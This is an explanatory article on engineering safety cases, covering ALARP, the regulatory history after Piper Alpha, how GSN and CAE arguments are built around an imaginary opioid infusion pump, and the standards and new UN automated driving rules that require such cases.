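# Safety cases: what a design-time safety argument shows, and what it cannot decide at run time

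## What is a safety case, and what does it claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do makers of military aircraft and infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. In many of these industries, a regulator reads the case before allowing the system into service. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the argument may concern a property other than safety, such as security or reliability.

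The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the ministry writes into contracts with its suppliers, gives a widely quoted definition of a safety case. It is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, but only for "a given application in a given environment". An older wording, still in the ministry's *Safety Case* glossary entry, has the clearer phrase "operating environment".

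"Structured" means that a reader can trace each conclusion to the reasons that support it. The "body of evidence" consists of tests, analyses, proofs and records. The ministry wants this evidence to be diverse, so that a mistake in one item does not undermine the whole argument, and it wants contractors to use methods that could also find evidence against their own case. The "given application" is what the system will be used for, and the "given environment" is the conditions in which people will use it. Use, environment, users and assumptions together make up the operating context, which every safety argument depends on. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, gives the example of a house brick, which is harmless in a wall but not when it falls off a scaffold, so nobody can argue that bricks are safe in general.

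In a safety case, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk combines the chance that somebody slips on it with how badly they would be hurt.

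The lecture slides *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) include a fault tree for an aircraft's brakes. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The failure at the top of this one is the loss of all wheel braking with no warning to the crew, and the requirement is that its probability be no more than 5 in 10 million over a five-hour flight. "This aircraft meets that requirement" is a claim, a statement that somebody has to support.

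The aircraft has normal, alternate and emergency brakes. The normal brakes can fail in three ways (loss of hydraulic supply, failure of hydraulic components, failure of the unit that commands braking), and the analysts allow each a probability of about 3.3 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 10,000 in total. They allow the alternate brakes 5 in 1,000. They take no credit for the emergency brakes or for the warning system, which means that they treat both as certain to fail. The sum is then

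0.0001 × 0.005 × 1 × 1 = 0.0000005

and the design just meets its target.

The tree is evidence, but it relies on assumptions that it does not prove. Multiplying the figures is valid only if the normal and alternate brakes fail independently, and a single event that damaged both sets of pipes would make that assumption false. Most of the figures are also budgets, which are targets the analysts set for the parts, and somebody still has to show that the parts meet them. The argument is the reasoning that fills these gaps. It explains why the tree includes every important cause, why the two sets of brakes are independent and why the real components are as reliable as their budgets require. Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, in notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

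Kelly found that the argument is the part of a safety case that authors most often neglect. Some of the cases he reviewed contained hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables, with little to connect them to the safety objectives. He summarizes that evidence is "unexplained" without an argument, which in turn is unfounded without evidence.

### How safe is acceptably safe?

Nobody can honestly argue that a useful machine will never hurt anyone. The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", but this definition doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. There are four common ways to decide that.

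The main test in British law is whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a mine or factory weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may stop only when the sacrifice would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE's extreme examples are spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which obviously is not. The test deliberately favours safety, so the law can require a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. The weighing matters less when risks are very low or very high. Under the defence standard, good practice and up-to-date codes can be enough for broadly acceptable risks, while an intolerable risk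 must be reduced whatever the cost.

A developer who is replacing an old system may claim instead that the new one is no less safe. A railway that replaces mechanical signals with software, for example, could compare how often each would let a train into an occupied stretch of track. HSE similarly requires companies that depart from recognised good practice to use measures that are "at least as effective" in controlling the risk. The comparison is easy to explain to the public, but it allows the new system to carry whatever risk people had learned to put up with in the old one.

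The brake requirement is a numerical target. Somebody has to choose the number in such a target, even though this type looks the most objective of the four. It is also hard to show that a system meets a target when the number is very small.

When a machine takes over a person's job, it is natural to compare it with a competent person doing that job. A driverless car might pass if it brakes for a child who runs out between parked cars at least as well as an attentive, sober driver would. The word "competent" matters because an average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. The criterion leaves open whether the car has to match the human in every situation or only overall across a year of driving. A car could halve the total number of crashes and still fail at a junction that any learner driver can handle.

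The same system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A pump that meets its numerical target fails the ALARP test if a cheap alarm would reduce the risk further. HSE also accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, so the plant can pass the ALARP test while being less safe than a new one. A safety case therefore needs to state its criterion before anyone can judge whether the evidence is enough.

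None of the four means zero risk. HSE warns its staff that harm will sometimes occur even where risk is ALARP. One accident therefore does not by itself refute a safety case, but it is a reason to reopen the case. The defence standard lists accidents and incidents among the sources of counter-evidence.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The safety case grew out of accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, describes the system that followed. An Act of 1965 requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to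 produce an adequate safety case and keep it up to date.

The chemical industry came next. In 1972 a government inquiry under Lord Robens concluded that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it. Two years later several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped from a plant at Flixborough after a badly executed modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. HSE set up a committee of experts. After another disaster, at Seveso in Italy, the committee's ideas shaped a European directive. From 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous processes had to write a safety report setting out what could go wrong and what they were doing about it.

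The offshore oil industry stayed outside all this until 6 July 1988, when an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, contains the Energy Secretary John Wakeham's statement on the day he published Cullen's report. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. But Cullen found that the system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, and that Occidental's senior managers "were too easily satisfied" that all was well.

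The principal one of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that each operator should carry out a formal safety assessment of its installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. The case would have to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew, and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. According to HSE, regulations that put some of the main recommendations into law took effect on 31 May 1993.

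Wakeham insisted that operators had always had the primary responsibility for safety, and legally he was right. The reform also made them responsible for showing that their platforms were safe. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the old regime as one rigid set of rules for every installation, enforced by inspectors. Under the new regime, operators had to identify the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could work safely.

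### Goals and prescriptions

Regulators call the older style of regulation prescriptive and the newer style goal-based. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to put up a one-metre rail at the edge. A goal-based rule requires the landowner to prevent people from falling over, and leaves the method open. Both kinds have long existed in law. Wilkinson quotes prescriptive British regulations from 1965 that banned using a power press after its tools had been set, until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal, requiring that every dangerous part of machinery "shall be securely fenced", without specifying which parts were dangerous or what the fence should look like.

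Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's aviation regulator, set out the case against prescriptive safety rules. A company that has followed every rule has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the rules and the people who wrote them get the blame, and safety comes to look like the regulator's job. Because rules are based on past experience, they are a poor guide to new technology and sometimes dangerous. They also fix best practice as it was when they were written, and eventually stop companies from adopting anything better.

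Specific rules also have advantages. Wilkinson reports that the power press rules, backed by active inspectors, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. A rule that someone can check in five minutes is useful where the machine is familiar and the danger well understood. Goals also give companies room to do less. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the offshore regime, argued that the oil industry resisted specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion. This objection is serious because letting companies choose their own methods protects the public only if someone competent can reject their choices. Wilkinson favours safety cases, but he too counts an independent regulator with real legal powers among the conditions for the system to work at all.

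In practice, a safety case regime mixes rules that require an end with rules that require a means. The US National Academies suggest classifying rules this way because people use labels such as "prescriptive" inconsistently. Under the British system that Wilkinson describes, the law first requires an end, and the operator chooses the means and writes them into the safety case. Once the regulator has accepted the case, running the plant in any other way is an offence, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptive rules.

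### Certificates, test reports and risk registers

A safety case is the reasoning an authority considers when deciding whether to allow a system's use. People sometimes confuse it with the paperwork around it, such as the certificate that records the authority's approval. In British defence, a contractor can write the safety case, but only an "accountable person", someone with the power to take executive decisions about safety, can judge that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

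A test report gives the results of particular tests, and it becomes evidence once an argument explains which claim the tests bear on and why those were the right tests to run. A risk register, which defence engineers keep as a hazard log, lists the known hazards and what the project is doing about each. The list can be long, accurate and current without giving any reason to think that the controls are sufficient or that nobody has missed a hazard.

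The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the case's arguments and evidence. Kelly points out that a company can have a document called "the Safety Case" without having a safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument. A safety case can also misrepresent the installation it describes. Wilkinson reports that regulators have seen well-run installations whose safety cases made them look worse than they were, and poor installations whose safety cases made them look better.

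### Design time and run time

Design time is the period before a system, or a change to it, is approved for use, and run time is the period in which the system operates. The two can alternate. When engineers modify a platform after twenty years of service, the modification has its own design time, and the defence standard requires the contractor to review and update the safety case to match. Most of the argument is still made at design time, so it has to cover in advance every set of conditions the system is likely to meet, whereas the system in operation meets them one at a time.

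A sound argument about a system in general may not settle what the system should do at a particular moment. A driverless car may have an excellent safety case for city streets in ordinary weather, but it still has to decide whether to pull out in front of a particular lorry, in the rain, with one camera partly covered in mud. Its designers may never have considered that combination. If the safety case does not settle the matter, something else has to, such as a monitor that checks conditions as they change, a simpler and safer mode to fall back on, or a person with the authority to stop the car. Those mechanisms need a justification too, and engineers disagree about how far the safety case itself can be revised while the system is running.

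## How is the argument built, step by step?

Engineers usually build a safety argument from the top down. They state the main claim, then break it into smaller claims until each of the smallest rests directly on a test result, an analysis or a record. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began to develop in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, sets out the notation's rules and a six-step procedure for using it.

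Suppose that a manufacturer wants to sell hospitals a pump that gives opioid painkillers such as morphine. The pump squeezes a tube running from a bag of fluid above the patient, pushing the fluid along at the rate a nurse has typed in. It has a sensor for air bubbles, a battery for when the patient walks to the bathroom, and a drug library, which is a table of the highest and lowest doses that the hospital allows for each drug. This pump and most of its figures are imaginary. The example borrows from *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009), which builds part of a case for a similar imaginary pump, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), which does the same for an insulin pump.

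### The top claim and its context

The procedure starts with the top claim, which GSN users call a goal and draw as a rectangle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises naming both the system and the way people will operate it. The manufacturer therefore writes "The pump is acceptably safe for giving opioid painkillers to adults on a surgical ward, when trained nurses operate it" rather than "The pump is safe." Hawkins stresses that writing this claim does not assume it is true, and the engineers are setting out to discover whether it is.

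The next step is to define the terms. "The pump" means the model in a particular design document, running a particular software version. "Opioid painkillers" means the drugs in the hospital's library, at the listed concentrations. "Trained" means that the nurse has passed a named course, and "surgical ward" needs a description of the staffing, noise and power sockets. Each definition is a context element, drawn as a rounded box and joined to the goal by a hollow-headed arrow.

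The sources disagree about whether to define "acceptably safe" at the top of the argument. Hawkins attaches a context element that defines the phrase to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). SCSC would leave it undefined there, because the argument underneath explains what it means. Hawkins's way is better for a reviewer, who otherwise has no independent standard for judging whether the argument is sufficient.

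The manufacturer also assumes, without showing it, that a nurse will reach the pump within five minutes of an alarm. In GSN, an assumption is drawn as an oval marked with the letter A, and the standard defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Assumptions are useful early in a project, when there is little evidence. The Ministry of Defence expects teams to replace them with evidence as testing and analysis proceed.

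A context element or an assumption applies to the goal it is attached to and to the whole argument beneath that goal. It does not have to be repeated lower down, which keeps the diagram small. For example, if a goal's context is a ward, a claim about a battery several levels below that goal refers to a battery on the ward.

### From hazards to evidence

The manufacturer next chooses a strategy, which explains how the smaller claims will support the larger one and which GSN users draw as a parallelogram. Here the strategy is to go through the hazards in the hazard log one at a time. The log is context for this strategy, which assumes that the log lists every credible hazard. The manufacturer can also add a justification, drawn as an oval marked J, to give the reason for choosing this approach. For a pump sold in the United States, the reason might be that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)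 recommends a safety case built on hazards. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) lists nine kinds to analyse, including electrical, software, biological and use hazards.

Four hazards are enough for the example. Over-delivery of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, and under-delivery leaves the patient in pain. Air in the line can enter the bloodstream as a bubble, which can kill the patient. Free flow happens when the tube comes loose from the mechanism and gravity drains the bag into the patient.

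A list of safety requirements can't replace the hazards in the argument, as Weinstock and Goodenough show with the example of the pump's battery. A typical requirement is that an alarm must start at least 10 minutes, and no more than 15 minutes, before the battery runs out. The pump may pass every laboratory test of this requirement, but nobody can tell from the results why ten minutes was chosen or whether anybody will hear the alarm.

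Starting from the hazard supplies the missing reasons. A flat battery stops the pump, which then delivers too little. Somebody must plug the pump in before the battery dies, so the warning has to come early enough for a nurse to finish what she is doing and walk over. If it comes too early, she may ignore it. The timing requirement is then one of several claims, along with the claims that nurses can hear the alarm and that ten minutes is enough on this ward.

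Weinstock and Goodenough also object to requirements such as "the pump delivers the prescribed amount". No pump can meet this requirement, because a pump cannot clear a blocked tube or correct a doctor's mistake. A claim that the pump controls the risk of a wrong dose is achievable, because the control can be an alarm that calls someone to help.

The manufacturer derives the other requirements in the same way. To prevent free flow, a clamp must shut the tube before the tube can leave the mechanism. To guard against air in the line, a sensor must stop the pump when a large enough bubble passes. Stopping the pump also stops the painkiller, so the manufacturer must add a claim that a nurse will clear the line and restart the pump in good time.

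Each new claim is a goal, and the procedure begins again with it. It ends when a goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The reference to that evidence is a solution, drawn as a circle. If the authors have not yet worked out the support for a goal, they put a hollow diamond beneath it to mark it as undeveloped. Written as an indented list, the tree looks like this:

- Goal 1: The pump is acceptably safe for giving opioid painkillers to adults on a surgical ward, when trained nurses operate it.
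  - Context: design document; drug library; description of the ward; training course; definition of "acceptably safe" as ALARP
  - Assumption: A nurse reaches the pump within five minutes of an alarm.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
    - Context: hazard log
    - Assumption: The hazard log lists every credible hazard.
    - Justification: The regulator recommends a case built on hazards.
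    - Goal 2: The risk from over-delivery is ALARP.
      - Goal 2.1: The pump refuses any rate above the drug library's limit.
        - Solution: software test results
      - Goal 2.2: Nurses enter the rate that the doctor prescribed.
        - Solution: keypad trial with ward nurses
        - Solution: records of checks by a second nurse
      - Goal 2.3: The pump delivers within 5% of the rate entered.
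        - Solution: flow measurements on a test bench
    - Goal 3: The risk from air in the line is ALARP.
      - Goal 3.1: The pump stops before a dangerous bubble reaches the patient.
        - Solution: bubble test results
      - Goal 3.2: A nurse clears the line and restarts the pump before the patient suffers.
        - Solution: timed drills on the ward
    - Goal 4: The risk from free flow is ALARP.
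      - Goal 4.1: A clamp shuts the tube before the tube can leave the mechanism.
        - Solution: mechanical test results
    - Goal 5: The risk from under-delivery is ALARP.
      - Goal 5.1: An alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out.
        - Solution: battery discharge tests
      - Goal 5.2: Nurses can hear the alarm anywhere on the ward.
        - Solution: sound measurements on the ward
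      - Goal 5.3: Ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to plug the pump in.
        - Solution: timed drills on the ward
      - Goal 5.4: The pump detects a blocked tube. (undeveloped)

In the drawn version, arrows with solid heads run from each goal to the goals or solutions beneath it. Together they represent the claim that the lower items, if true, are enough to establish that goal. This claim may be wrong, and SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not make an argument true. The Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly made diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour". It also notes in its guidance that reviewers find it harder to spot what an argument leaves out than to check what is there.

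The tree above has a gap of this kind. Goal 2 is the claim that the risk from over-delivery is as low as reasonably practicable, but the three goals beneath it are only claims that three safeguards work. Nothing in that branch shows that the manufacturer considered a fourth safeguard and found its cost grossly disproportionate. Goals 3, 4 and 5 have the same gap, which is easier to overlook than the diamond under Goal 5.4 because the notation has no symbol for an omission.

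### The unstated warrant

GSN and its main rival both derive from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people argue when they cannot prove their conclusion. In his model, a claim rests on grounds, which are the facts offered to support it. A warrant is the reason those facts support the claim, and backing is whatever makes the warrant trustworthy. A qualifier, such as "probably", indicates how strong the claim is. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail.

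For Goal 5.1, the grounds might be that in 200 discharge tests the alarm always started 10 to 15 minutes before the pump stopped. The claim is that it will do the same on the ward. The warrant connecting them is that the tests were representative of use on the ward. A survey of the hospital's batteries could be the backing. The qualifier might be "almost always", and one rebuttal is that a battery may be older than any in the tests.

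The argument depends heavily on the warrant. Weinstock and Goodenough point out that old batteries lose power faster than new ones and that the electrical load changes how long a battery lasts. If the laboratory had used only new batteries, it could have produced the same 200 successes, but the results would have been a poor guide to performance on the ward. A reader who sees only the claim and the test report cannot tell whether the laboratory used only new batteries.

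Authors leave out the warrant more often than any other part of the argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, quote Toulmin's description of warrants as ways of arguing that are "implicitly relied on", which suggests why authors omit them. For example, a battery engineer knows why discharge tests matter and sees no need to write it down. The regulator, who may be a software specialist, then has to reconstruct the reasoning. Kelly found readers of safety cases having to guess at an unwritten argument.

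SCSC calls a jump that skips a step in the argument a "leap of faith". In its example, the claim that a factory press is safe rests directly on the claim that a cage surrounds the drive belts. The reader has to work out the missing step, that the belts could trap an operator's hands. Authors can fix this by adding goals between the two claims.

GSN does not require authors to explain why evidence supports a goal. A strategy is optional, and the SCSC rules allow it only to describe the reasoning, so deleting every strategy would leave the argument's logic intact. An author can therefore connect a test report to a goal with one arrow and give no reason. Careful authors add a further goal, such as "the tests represent use on the ward", and find evidence for that too.

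### The same branch in CAE

The rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, the London consultancy where Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra worked. It has fewer kinds of box. A CAE claim is the same as Toulmin's, evidence corresponds to his grounds, and the argument combines his warrant with its backing. Goal 5.1 and its evidence might become:

- Claim: On the ward, an alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out.
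  - Argument: The pump will behave on the ward as it did in the tests, because the test batteries matched the ward's batteries in age and load.
    - Evidence: discharge test results
    - Evidence: survey of battery ages and loads on the ward
    - Evidence (assumption): The hospital replaces every battery after two years.

The reason now has its own box between the claim and the evidence, and an author who has no reason must leave that box visibly empty. Filling it in also showed that the GSN branch, which had only the discharge tests, was missing evidence. An author could not honestly write the CAE argument without the survey.

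CAE is less helpful than GSN for showing the limits of a claim. Bishop and colleagues count assumptions as evidence, along with facts and lower-level claims, whereas GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions and a rule for how far down the argument they apply. An engineer can express the same argument in either notation, but the part they are most likely to leave out differs.

Bishop and colleagues also sort arguments by type. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules to reach a yes or no, as a mathematical proof does. Probabilistic arguments use statistics to reach a number. Qualitative arguments rely on something only indirectly linked to the result, such as staff experience. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments, then probabilistic, then qualitative. For the pump, a proof that the software rejects every rate above the limit would be deterministic, whereas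 nurses' training records can support only a qualitative argument about typing errors.

### Confidence in the argument

A reviewer could keep asking fair questions about every box, such as whether the flow meter was accurate or whether the people who compiled the hazard log were competent. But answering them all inside the tree would add so much detail, such as calibration certificates, that the argument about the clamp and the bubble sensor would be hard to follow. Hawkins describes the usual result as large and often rambling arguments in which readers struggle to find the core.

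Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed two separate but linked arguments. The safety argument, which Hawkins now calls the risk argument, contains only things that play a direct part in causing or preventing a hazard, such as the clamp. The qualifications of the engineer who tested the clamp go into a confidence argument, which contains the reasons to trust the safety argument. A small solid square on an arrow or a box, called an assurance claim point, shows that a confidence argument exists for that point. Bishop and colleagues likewise recommend one tree of claims about the system and another about the quality of the safety case.

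Hawkins has the developers stop after each new level of the argument and look for reasons to doubt it, which engineers call defeaters. In his insulin pump example, the developers first assume that the hazard log is complete. They then learn that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, a hazard missing from the log. They add the hazard to the log and a new goal to the tree. They also replace the assumption with a confidence argument about the process, people and reviews that produced the log.

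Some hazards appear only once people use the pump, so Hawkins adds an operational argument about what has to happen in service. It includes the claims that users know how to report new hazards and that they follow the manual. Training records and independent audits support the second claim. The developers write these claims at design time, but much of the evidence cannot exist until the pumps are in use, so the operational argument is still partly unsupported when the pump is approved.

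Confidence arguments also need a stopping point. An SCSC example about an insulin pump covers even the possibility that the word processor corrupted the design document. It treats this risk as acceptable, partly because tests of the real pump would probably reveal the error. Hawkins would pursue only doubts serious enough to threaten the case. This is sensible, but the developers still have to judge which doubts those are.

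### Patterns and modules

A company that makes several pumps will write much the same argument many times. An argument pattern is a reusable version with blanks to fill in. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote their battery goal this way, with a symbol in place of the number of minutes. GSN marks such a blank with a small triangle. For very repetitive arguments, SCSC allows authors to publish one template and a table of entries to fill it. In its example, the template is used to argue that a piece of software contributes acceptably little to a hazard, and the table lists pairs of software and hazard, such as fuel control software and fuel starvation.

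Patterns save work and pass on experience, but filling in a blank is much easier than checking that the reasoning still applies. Ten minutes may suit a busy ward but not one where a single nurse covers two floors. SCSC therefore expects every pattern to describe when it applies, what it assumes and what work remains after using it.

No single team knows enough to write the whole argument for a large system, so GSN lets teams divide it into modules. Weinstock and Goodenough's pump has a barcode reader that scans the patient's wristband, and their argument refers to a separate assurance case for the barcode reader. In modular GSN, the team writing the pump's argument would cite a claim from the barcode reader's module as an "away goal" and leave the supporting argument in that module. The barcode reader's supplier can publish that claim and its context while keeping the rest of the argument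 private.

However, the supplier cannot claim that the reader is safe. Bishop and colleagues point out that safety depends on where a component operates, so a component's safety case can establish only that the component "does what it says on the tin", for example that it reads labels with a stated accuracy and fails in known ways. The pump's safety case must still show that the reader suits the job and does not interfere with the rest of the pump.

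Anyone combining modules also has to check that their contexts match. SCSC describes a module that needs some property to hold seven days a week, and another that offers it only from Monday to Friday. Even if the second module is flawless and has ample evidence for weekdays, the combined argument fails because that evidence doesn't cover weekends.

### Taking the pump home

Now suppose the hospital wants to send patients home with the pump. The hardware, software and test results all stay the same, but the context changes from a surgical ward to a private house, and the operator from a trained nurse to the patient or a relative. The assumption that a nurse arrives within five minutes becomes false, because a nurse visits once a day. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) describes infusion pumps as intended for use in a health care facility, so home use also falls outside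 that description.

Since the context applies to the whole tree, the manufacturer has to re-examine every claim in it. The results vary:

| Claim | After the move home |
|---|---|
| 2.1 The pump refuses rates above the limit | Keeps its support, although a limit chosen for a supervised patient may be too high |
| 2.2 Nurses enter the prescribed rate | Loses its support: the trial tested nurses, and there is no second nurse to check |
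| 2.3 Delivery is within 5% of the rate | Keeps its support if the bench tests covered household temperatures and bag heights |
| 3.1 The pump stops for a dangerous bubble | Keeps its support |
| 3.2 A nurse clears the line in time | Loses its support |
| 4.1 The clamp prevents free flow | Keeps its support |
| 5.1 The battery alarm starts on time | In doubt: families may charge and replace batteries differently |
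| 5.2 Nurses can hear the alarm | Loses its support: the relative may be asleep behind a closed door |
| 5.3 Ten minutes is long enough | Loses its support: nobody may be in the house |
| 5.4 The pump detects a blocked tube | Never had any support |

The losses then spread upwards, because a goal needs all the goals beneath it. Goals 2, 3 and 5 lose their support even though some of their parts are sound. Only Goal 4 keeps its support, because a clamp works the same way whoever is in the room. Goal 1 needs all four of these goals, so it loses its support too.

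None of this proves that the pump is dangerous at home. Hawkins distinguishes a challenge that shows a claim is false from one that shows its support doesn't establish it, and the four losses in the table are the second kind. A daughter looking after one patient might respond faster than a nurse looking after twelve, but the drills on the ward provide no evidence about how fast she would respond.

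The manufacturer could try to rebuild the lost branches by locking the keypad, sending alarms to a relative's phone and repeating the trials with families. Giving a longer battery warning is less straightforward, because Weinstock and Goodenough's objection to early alarms also applies at home. Even if every old claim were repaired, the argument would need new branches, because the hazard log describes a hospital ward. It omits home hazards such as a toddler pulling at the tube or a power cut with no backup generator, so the assumption that it lists every credible hazard also fails.

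## Which standards and regulators ask for a safety case, and what must it contain?

The industry and country determine whether the pump's manufacturer must write a safety case and whether anyone outside the company can reject it. Some standards describe the form of an assurance case for any kind of system but don't require anyone to write one. Industry-specific rules set out when a company needs a safety case and who must be satisfied with it, but often don't specify the form of the argument.

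### Standards for the form of the argument

The most general standard for the structure of an assurance case is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (second edition, 2022). It requires a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, which can be written in any notation. It specifies how these parts must fit together, but not how good they must be. The GSN Community Standard (third version, 2021) covers only one notation, Goal Structuring Notation.

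The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (version 2.3, 2023) mainly for people who write software tools. It defines the kinds of element an assurance case can have and the permitted links between them, so one company can draw an argument in GSN and another can open the same file in a CAE tool. Authors can also mark a claim as assumed, still needing support or defeated, so a program can list the marked weak points in a large argument.

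### Rules that require a case

The sector rules differ most in who has to accept the case. The table gives the edition of each and compares them.

| Rule | What triggers the case | Who writes it | Who accepts it | When it must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence: Def Stan 00-56 (2023) | A Ministry of Defence contract that includes the standard | Usually the contractor | The accountable person for the system | After modifications, incidents or new counter-evidence |
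| UK nuclear: site licence conditions, with the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles (2014) | Any operation on a licensed site that may affect safety | The licence holder | The licence holder's own reviewers, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation for the most important steps | Before modifications, and at periodic reviews, normally every ten years |
| European rail: EN 50129 (2018) | Approval of safety-related electronic signalling | The supplier, or whoever installs the system | The safety authority, helped by an independent assessor | When the system or its application changes |
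| Cars: ISO 26262 (2018) | Development of electronics whose failure could hurt someone (voluntary) | The manufacturer, with its suppliers | Reviewers independent of the project, often in the same company | When the design changes |
| Autonomous products: UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | A developer's decision to follow the standard | The developer | The developer, after an independent assessment | After changes, and as data arrive from operation |
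| English health IT: DCB0129 (2018) | Supply of a health IT system for use in England | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's own clinical safety officer and managers | With new releases and after safety incidents |
| English health IT: DCB0160 (2018) | Use of such a system by a hospital or other care provider | The care provider | The provider's own clinical safety officer and managers | When the system or the way staff use it changes |
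| US infusion pumps: FDA guidance (2014) | An application to sell a new or changed pump (recommended, not compulsory) | The manufacturer | FDA | When a change is large enough to need a new application |

Under the nuclear, rail and pump rules, a public authority can stop a system before it is used. Under the English health rules, each organisation accepts its own safety case, although the clinical safety officer who signs it must be a registered clinician. ISO 26262 leaves the decision to the industry. Woolfson's worry about how much discretion goal-based rules give companies therefore applies much more to hospital software and car electronics than to reactors.

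The two English standards address the problem that arose when the pump was moved off the ward. The software maker's case can only describe a typical hospital, so DCB0160 requires each hospital to write a second case for its own staff, wards and other computer systems. Under EN 50129, a supplier similarly writes one case for a product, such as a device that detects trains, another for a general type of use, and a third for the installation at a particular station. The third case covers details such as the station's wiring, which nobody could have checked at the factory.

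EN 50129 is also unusually precise about what a safety case must contain. The case must define the system, report on quality management and safety management, give technical reasons why the design is safe, refer to the safety cases of other systems it relies on, and draw a conclusion. The technical part must list the conditions that users have to observe for the argument to hold.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. An automated car can mistake a pedestrian for a road sign without any malfunction, so the industry needed more than ISO 26262. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) comes from a MISRA working group whose 2019 guidelines covered only the argument that ISO 26262 requires. The group has since widened its work to highly automated vehicles and their whole life, from development to scrapping. UL 4600 was designed for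 such vehicles from the start. It consists largely of prompts that a developer must address in the safety case, and calls for safety performance indicators to check the claims in service. Some developers of general-purpose AI models have also adopted the term "safety case" in their safety frameworks.

### The UN regulations on automated driving

The largest new demand for safety cases comes from the United Nations. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

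The rules exist in two versions, with largely the same technical content, because there are two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

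Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the earliest it can take effect is about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date that is too early, about a month after the June vote.

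The global regulation was established by the vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to begin that process or give written notice that they cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley writes that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly adding a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027, according to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

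Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that, unlike ordinary vehicle standards, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

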